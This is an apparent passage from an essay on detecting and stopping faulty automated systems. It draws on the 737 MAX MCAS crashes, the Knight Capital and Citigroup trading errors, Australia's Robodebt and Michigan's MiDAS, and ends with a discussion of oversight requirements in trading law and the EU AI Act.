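The short movements in the second period were probably ordinary speed trim, because MCAS was not designed to act with the flaps extended. The crew then retracted the flaps again, apparently without discussing it, and MCAS resumed. It gave 26 commands in the last six and a half minutes, about one every 15 seconds, and the pilots trimmed nose up at least 34 times.

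For five minutes the captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He had to trim for longer than MCAS did because the motor ran faster for MCAS than for his switches. His corrections kept the stabiliser close to a normal position and so masked the fault, which showed instead in the effort they required. An automatic controller can mask a fault in the same way.

Meanwhile, the first officer was trying to find and complete the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain had first asked for its memorised steps at 6:21:37, but the first officer didn't start reading the checklist until 6:25:17. The crew told air traffic control that they had a flight control problem, but they never identified it as a runaway stabiliser.

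At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's timeline includes no briefing about how much the captain had been trimming. The next MCAS command lasted eight seconds, and the first officer responded with one second of nose-up trim. He pulled on the column with increasing force, eventually more than 100 pounds, but the stabiliser was by then too far nose down for this to hold altitude. The recording ended 66 seconds after the captain's request.

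### Ethiopian 302

The third crew recognised the trim problem sooner. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed, and a general caution light came on.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the trim commands from preliminary recorder data:

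1. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser trimmed nose down for nine seconds.
2. About three seconds later, the captain trimmed nose up but only partly reversed the movement.
3. Five seconds after he stopped, a second nose-down command began. He fully reversed this one, which still left the uncorrected part of the first.
4. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.
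5. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up commands that moved the stabiliser, so the motor must have been back on.
6. Five seconds after those commands, the stabiliser trimmed nose down again and the aircraft began to dive.

According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary findings, three of the four automatic commands moved the stabiliser. The other presumably came while the motor was off.

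On this flight, the crew recognised the problem well within the time budget and chose the right procedure after two nose-down movements, but they did not have an effective remedy in time. The cutout switches prevent further electric trim but leave the stabiliser where it is, so the pilots still had to pull hard to keep the aircraft level. According to the same summary, they found that trimming by hand did not work. They may have reconnected the motor because it offered the only other way to trim, although the recorder data can't establish their reason.

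### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It classified this hazard as "major", meaning that it would be rare and might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The two more serious categories, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", bring stricter design requirements.

According to the NTSB, the classification depended on assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise unwanted trim, immediately trim the other way to relieve the force on the column, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if nose-down trim continued.

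Boeing tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. They did not get the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings, because the test did not simulate the false sensor reading that would have caused these along with the unwanted trim. The test therefore showed whether pilots could handle unwanted trim without those warnings, a situation none of the three crews faced.

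In both accidents, the captain began his first correction 11 or 12 seconds after the nose-down trim started, when the command had already finished. The Lion Air captain later became much quicker, and in his last five minutes of flying he reversed two-thirds of the 21 commands within five seconds. By then he was trimming almost as Boeing expected, but he did not recognise a runaway. A pilot can correct each unwanted action promptly without concluding that the system is faulty.

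The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect pilots' responses.

### Why it did not look like a runaway

Boeing expected crews to recognise a runaway from "continuous" unintended nose-down trim. If a motor is stuck on, a pilot who stops trimming sees the trim wheel still turning. The Lion Air captain instead saw the wheel turn nose down for a few seconds, reverse when he pressed his trim switch, stop when he released it and stay still for at least five seconds. During the last six and a half minutes of the flight, the wheel spent roughly a third of the time turning nose down, a third turning nose up and a third not moving.

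Each time the pilot pressed the switch, he had evidence that the trim worked. The pauses between movements also made them look more like speed trim, which normally acts in short bursts. Only the whole sequence was clearly abnormal, and to see that, he had to remember earlier commands while flying by hand with a vibrating control column and repeated calls from air traffic control.

The FAA changed the instructions after the first accident. In an emergency directive issued on 7 November 2018, it explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Later crews, including Ethiopian 302's, had this guidance, but the Lion Air pilots had to work out for themselves that intermittent trim movement called for the runaway procedure.

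### How much depended on the crew

There is still a serious case that better flying could have prevented the first accident. The runaway procedure would have stopped the nose-down trim whatever its cause, and the captain of flight 043 used it successfully without having heard of MCAS. On flight 610, the first officer did not perform the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and was slow to find the checklist. His training records already described difficulty handling the aircraft and identifying the right checklist. The captain had kept control by trimming, so the first officer could presumably have done the same. KNKT criticises both the crew's performance and the design of MCAS.

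US investigators made a similar complaint about the Ethiopian inquiry. According to the flight-tracking company Flightradar24, Ethiopia's final report named only MCAS activation as the probable cause. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments on the draft because the final report had left them out. In those comments, the agency said the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). An investigation that considers only the software could miss problems in training and teamwork that would matter in other emergencies.

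Flight 043 is weak evidence that any competent crew would have coped. Its captain knew before departure that the sensor had been replaced. He had handed over the flying, which left him free to watch the trim, and a third pilot noticed the dive. Even so, he waited for three automatic trim movements before using the switches. He later told investigators that he had felt a sense of panic and that the noise of the stick shaker had made communication difficult.

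Air traffic control gave the crew of Lion Air flight 610 eight heading instructions after they reported a control problem, partly because they had not declared an emergency. When investigators recreated the flight in Boeing's simulator, the pilots said that the radio calls significantly increased their workload. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. In laboratory experiments, people also miss more automation failures when they have other tasks to do.

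The MAX was supposed to display an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled this alert on aircraft without an optional display, which only about a fifth of airlines had bought. The alert required no specific action from pilots, so it might not have saved flight 610 once the plane was in the air. But on the aircraft's previous flight, it would probably have led the captain to report the disagreement and the engineers to check the sensor.

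Criticizing the crews is compatible with criticizing the design. The NTSB notes that industry experts generally want aircraft systems designed to limit the consequences of any human error. Some pilots will always be slower, less experienced or more distracted than others, and an aircraft has to remain safe when they fly it.

### An illustration: counting opposed commands

A simple count of opposed commands might have warned the crew of Lion Air 610. Under one hypothetical rule, software would count an opposed command whenever a pilot trimmed nose up during an automatic nose-down movement or within ten seconds of its end. It would give a warning at the third opposed command within a minute. Nobody has tested this rule in flight.

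| Version of the rule | Warning on flight 610 | Time left in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Counts opposed commands at any flap setting | 6:23:39 | 8 minutes 15 seconds |
| Counts them only with the flaps fully up | 6:26:06 | 5 minutes 48 seconds |

The first version warns earlier, but the third opposed command it counts is one of the short movements that were probably normal speed trim. The second version excludes those movements and still leaves more than five minutes. A warning based on position would have been less useful, because the captain kept returning the stabiliser to between 4.5 and 6.3 units.

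The pilot's opposition to automatic trim commands is also more informative here than the direction of the commands alone. Speed trim normally gives several commands in the same direction when an aircraft steadily loses speed, so a test that assumes commands are independent and equally likely to go either way would give false alarms. Under that assumption, five commands in a row would all be nose down only once in 32 sequences. A pilot who keeps reversing the commands adds evidence that they are unwanted.

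The captain of flight 043 did something similar by eye when he acted after three automatic movements. The rule would not have helped the crew of Ethiopian 302, who used the cutout switches after only two opposed commands. A threshold of two would have warned them at about the time they were already discussing the switches.

Hindsight makes the rule look better than it is. The threshold of three comes from flights already known to be faulty, and the choice to count trim comes from knowing what caused the crashes. The crew had plausible reasons to concentrate on airspeed instead. The accident reports also don't show how often pilots oppose speed trim on ordinary flights. If one normal flight in 10,000 met the rule, a fleet making a million flights a year would get 100 false warnings a year. Designers would need to test the rule against recordings from many thousands of normal flights before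 installing it.

An additional warning would not necessarily have attracted attention in a cockpit that already had so many. It would have had to identify the trim as the problem and include an instruction to restore neutral trim before using the cutout switches. Software that used a count to stop the commands might have been more useful, since it would not have depended on the pilots noticing anything.

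### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return to service in November 2020. According to the FAA, Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, so that one false reading should not activate MCAS. After MCAS activates once, the software also prevents it from activating again until the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack.

MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim system, originally reset whenever a pilot corrected it, which allowed it to activate again. The revised version can activate again only after there is evidence that the condition that triggered it has ended. On flight 610, a limit of one activation would have left the captain with a single nose-down movement of about 2.3 units to reverse, instead of repeated movements that the crew had to counter until the crash.

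Limiting repeated activations would not have been enough. If a sensor reads 21 degrees too high, its reading can still fall below the threshold when the true angle becomes very small, for example in a descent, and MCAS could then activate again. A single large movement could also be dangerous. Boeing therefore limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch with the column. A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and stops faulty trim commands from either.

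Such a limit has a drawback when repeated action is necessary. If the angle of attack really stayed high after a pilot reversed MCAS, the revised system would not trim again. This is acceptable on the MAX because pilots can lower the nose themselves, but the same limit on an insulin pump could withhold doses that its wearer needs.

Boeing also restored the missing sensor alert, revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training. But the FAA no longer accepted quick crew action as the main protection. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

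## Failures in share trading and in benefit payments

A faulty trading program can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour, while a faulty benefit system can harm people for years. Official findings on four failures, two of each kind, suggest that lack of time is not the main obstacle to stopping such systems, because benefit agencies have much more time than traders but do not find it much easier.

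### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

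The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares traded for each customer's order, and Power Peg stopped sending smaller orders once the total was reached. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

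In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order and 1,500 a second. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown the fault almost at once, but Knight had no such check.

Knight's imbalance was obvious only in the separate figures for each stock. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Subtracting one from the other would have shown a position of only about $350 million, when the firm was exposed to price changes on about $6.65 billion.

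Knight's staff had some warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, for trading before the 9:30 opening, had triggered the messages, but the cause was the same missed server. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC argues that making them part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, but anyone reading them would have had to recognise the name of a function unused for nine years.

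Senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up at the opening in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to orders. The account had a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that amount within the first second. But nothing connected the limit to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it or give an alert. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

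Knight therefore spent most of the time diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do. Its technology team could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

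Knight had received an earlier, smaller warning about its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value, and so created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the sequence:

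| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | A box with 711 warnings appears, and the trader overrides those that can be overridden |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm begins to process the order; within six seconds, 284 alerts reach a monitoring desk |
| 09:07 | The trader notices that something is wrong |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
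| 09:31 | A second monitoring team sends an email about the incident to the first |

Only 18 of the 711 warnings were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader could dismiss the other 646 together without reading them, much as doctors dismiss drug warnings. The mistake was harder to notice because a data feed was missing and the software had no price for the index. It multiplied the quantity by −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

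The hard blocks had stopped $248 billion of the order. Later checks blocked or suspended about $170 billion more, which left roughly $25 billion free to trade. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order. If it had sold everything at once, no one would have had time to correct the mistake. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

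Neither monitoring team helped. The desk that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the covering desk didn't escalate the 284 alerts. The covering staff were busy phoning other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

The trader was finally alerted by a figure with the wrong sign. A risk screen should have shown that the desk stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares, but it showed a position of minus $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader noticed this after hundreds of warnings had failed, probably because he or she had a definite expectation to compare the figure with.

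The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the error.

A year earlier, Citigroup's software had sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped the orders by 14:45, after 1,066,493 of them. At a constant rate, that many orders would take about half an hour, so they had probably begun some 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. The people monitoring orders at Citigroup saw no warning because a software bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders four months earlier, and, like doctors, they didn't notice that an alert was missing.

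### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme commonly known as Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's method of averaging people's income was inaccurate and unlawful.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the year's income equally among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights with no income. The person owes nothing, but averaging assigns them $1,000 of income in every fortnight. Each payment therefore appears to have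 been $450 too high, and the scheme calculates a debt of $5,850.

Averaging errors tend to hurt claimants because people usually claim benefits when they earn least. Averaging can also hide an overpayment. If a claimant earned $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, the average would be $100 and a small overpayment would disappear. That claimant would get no debt notice, because the scheme acted only when its calculation showed a debt. It therefore selected the errors that hurt claimants.

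Before the process was automated, officers carried out about 20,000 manual reviews a year, according to an extract from the commission's report reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). By the weeks before Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. That is roughly a fiftyfold increase, although a notice only opened a case, whereas an officer's review examined one.

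Officials could see this without a chart, and they had also known about the legal problem since before the scheme began. LSJ reports that in January and February 2015 the social services department told the department designing the scheme that the law would have to change. The commission found that the proposal later sent to Cabinet was misleading.

By the end of 2016 public criticism was intense. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, also ruled against the scheme in first-tier decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous rulings that rejected averaging. Ministers and senior officials could have ended the practice at any time. They changed the scheme repeatedly, and Services Australia, which now administers benefits, lists four versions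 under different names. But the government didn't stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, more than four and a half years after the pilot started.

In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averaging. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. Refunds could not undo all of the harm. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. For some people, the time budget was far shorter than the years the government took to cancel the debts.

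### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and, when they differed, could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud. According to state and court documents, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work, and recorded a finding of fraud if no answer came within ten days. The state could then demand the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect it from wages or tax refunds.

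Claimants alleged that MiDAS also spread a person's earnings evenly over a period and treated a mismatch as evidence of fraud, according to a federal appeals court's summary in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). If so, the error was much the same as Robodebt's, but the resulting accusation was more serious.

The agency stopped making fraud findings without human review in 2015, after almost two years. It later re-examined 22,427 fully automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. It also reversed about 44% of roughly 31,000 other findings involving some human work. People may have handled a different mix of cases, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much they helped, but a 44% reversal rate shows that human involvement was poor protection against wrong findings.

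These errors, too, went against claimants, because the agency was reviewing only accusations of fraud. Such a review can't find fraud that MiDAS missed. Even so, the high error rate would have been easy to discover early. An official who rechecked 20 random automatic findings would typically have found 18 or 19 of them to be wrong.

Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

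### Appeals as a second signal

An appeal gives an agency an independent judgment on whether a particular debt was correct, which a count of debts can't provide. Suppose an agency raises 1,000 debts a week, people appeal against 50 of them, and 10 of those appeals normally succeed. A fault then raises the number of successful appeals to 30 a week. If appeals are independent, the normal weekly number of successes has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a control chart would have its upper limit between 18 and 19 and give an alarm in the first week of affected decisions.

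But those decisions arrive late. If an appeal takes six months, the agency will have raised about 26,000 more debts before the first result. Appeals are also a biased sample, because people with strong cases or good advice are more likely to appeal. A 60% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 60% of all debts are wrong.

The number of appeals can also mislead. Someone who never sees a fraud notice can't contest it, and someone who can't find old payslips may pay rather than appeal. A fault in how an agency notifies people could therefore produce many wrongful debts and few appeals, which managers might take as a sign that claimants accept the decisions.

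A single reversal can still show that the system is faulty, without a trend across cases, if it concerns the rule rather than the facts of one person's case. When a tribunal decides that averaged income doesn't prove a debt, its reasoning applies to every debt calculated that way. Someone with authority over the whole scheme then has to read the decision, and the agency has to change its practice or challenge the ruling in a higher court. If the agency only cancels that person's debt, the system will keep making the same error for everyone else.

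Australia had no reliable way of bringing important first-tier tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends setting up a system to do this and publishing rulings with significant legal conclusions. The Australian Government has since acknowledged that checks and balances should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

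### Would monitoring have prevented these failures?

Investigators often recommend better monitoring after a failure, but in all four cases somebody already had access to signs of trouble.

| Case | Who could see the signs | Who could stop the system | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Senior staff, from the opening of the market | The technology team, without guidance on when to disconnect | 45 minutes |
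| Citigroup, 2022 | The trader and two monitoring teams | The trader, who cancelled the order | 14 minutes |
| Robodebt | Officials, tribunal members and the press | Ministers and senior officials | More than four and a half years |
| MiDAS | The agency, from its own case files | The agency's managers | Almost two years |

At Knight, an alarm comparing trades with orders would have helped only if it led to a quick stop. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If the loss had built up evenly, Knight would still have lost around $50 million even if a team had disconnected the router after five minutes. An automatic limit could have acted within seconds. At Citigroup, which had two monitoring teams and hundreds of alerts, the most convincing remedy is also an automatic limit. However, a limit that is too low will block legitimate trades, and somebody must keep limits up to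 date. Citigroup had loosened its limit on price movements from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error.

The case for monitoring looks stronger in benefit agencies than in share trading, because people had time to deliberate. But Robodebt's managers would have read a control chart of its notices only as a sign that automation was working as planned. The government had introduced the scheme as a budget measure to recover money, so a rise in debts could look like success. The same rise would have alarmed an official whose job was to protect claimants. Unless people had agreed beforehand on what a rise meant, the count could support either view.

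The financial figures could be misread in the same way, because money recovered from people who owed nothing looks like a saving until the government has to return it. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party, cites the commission's conclusion that the scheme cost the government a net $565 million.

A better measure would have been the share of debts that an independent reviewer found to be wrong in a random sample. In Michigan, even a very small sample would have been decisive. An agency could agree in advance to suspend automatic decisions if, say, more than 10% of the sample is wrong, and name the official who must suspend them. This would make inaction harder to excuse, but it wouldn't guarantee a response. Australian officials continued even after they had received direct warnings about the law, which were more specific than any statistic.

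### What the law now requires

Trading law contains many of these safeguards. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit and capital limits, as well as erroneous and duplicate orders. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule doesn't specifically require a stop button, but the SEC faulted Knight for giving staff no guidance on when to disconnect. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

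EU law is more detailed. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the EU's main law on financial markets, firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. After an algorithm has executed a strategy a set number of times, the system must also switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

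Imposing such duties does not ensure that firms meet them. The US rule was in force when Knight failed, and Britain had similar requirements in 2022, when Citigroup's London desk made its error. The two regulators later fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million for breaching those requirements and other rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The Act sets no general limit on how many decisions a system may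 make before someone checks it.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, criticised the draft for requiring effective oversight while giving little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text is still general and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The listed uses include decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, but not share trading.

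Even after 2027, a European version of Robodebt might fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26. The EDPS guidance is deliberately broader and includes automated decisions that involve no AI.

Australia's Royal Commission avoided this problem by addressing automated decisions in general. Its report recommends that the government consider a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear route to review, and with the rules and algorithms published so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends considering a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. The powers the commission describes for this body don't include stopping a system. The government accepted all of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but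 accepting these two commits it only to considering the changes.
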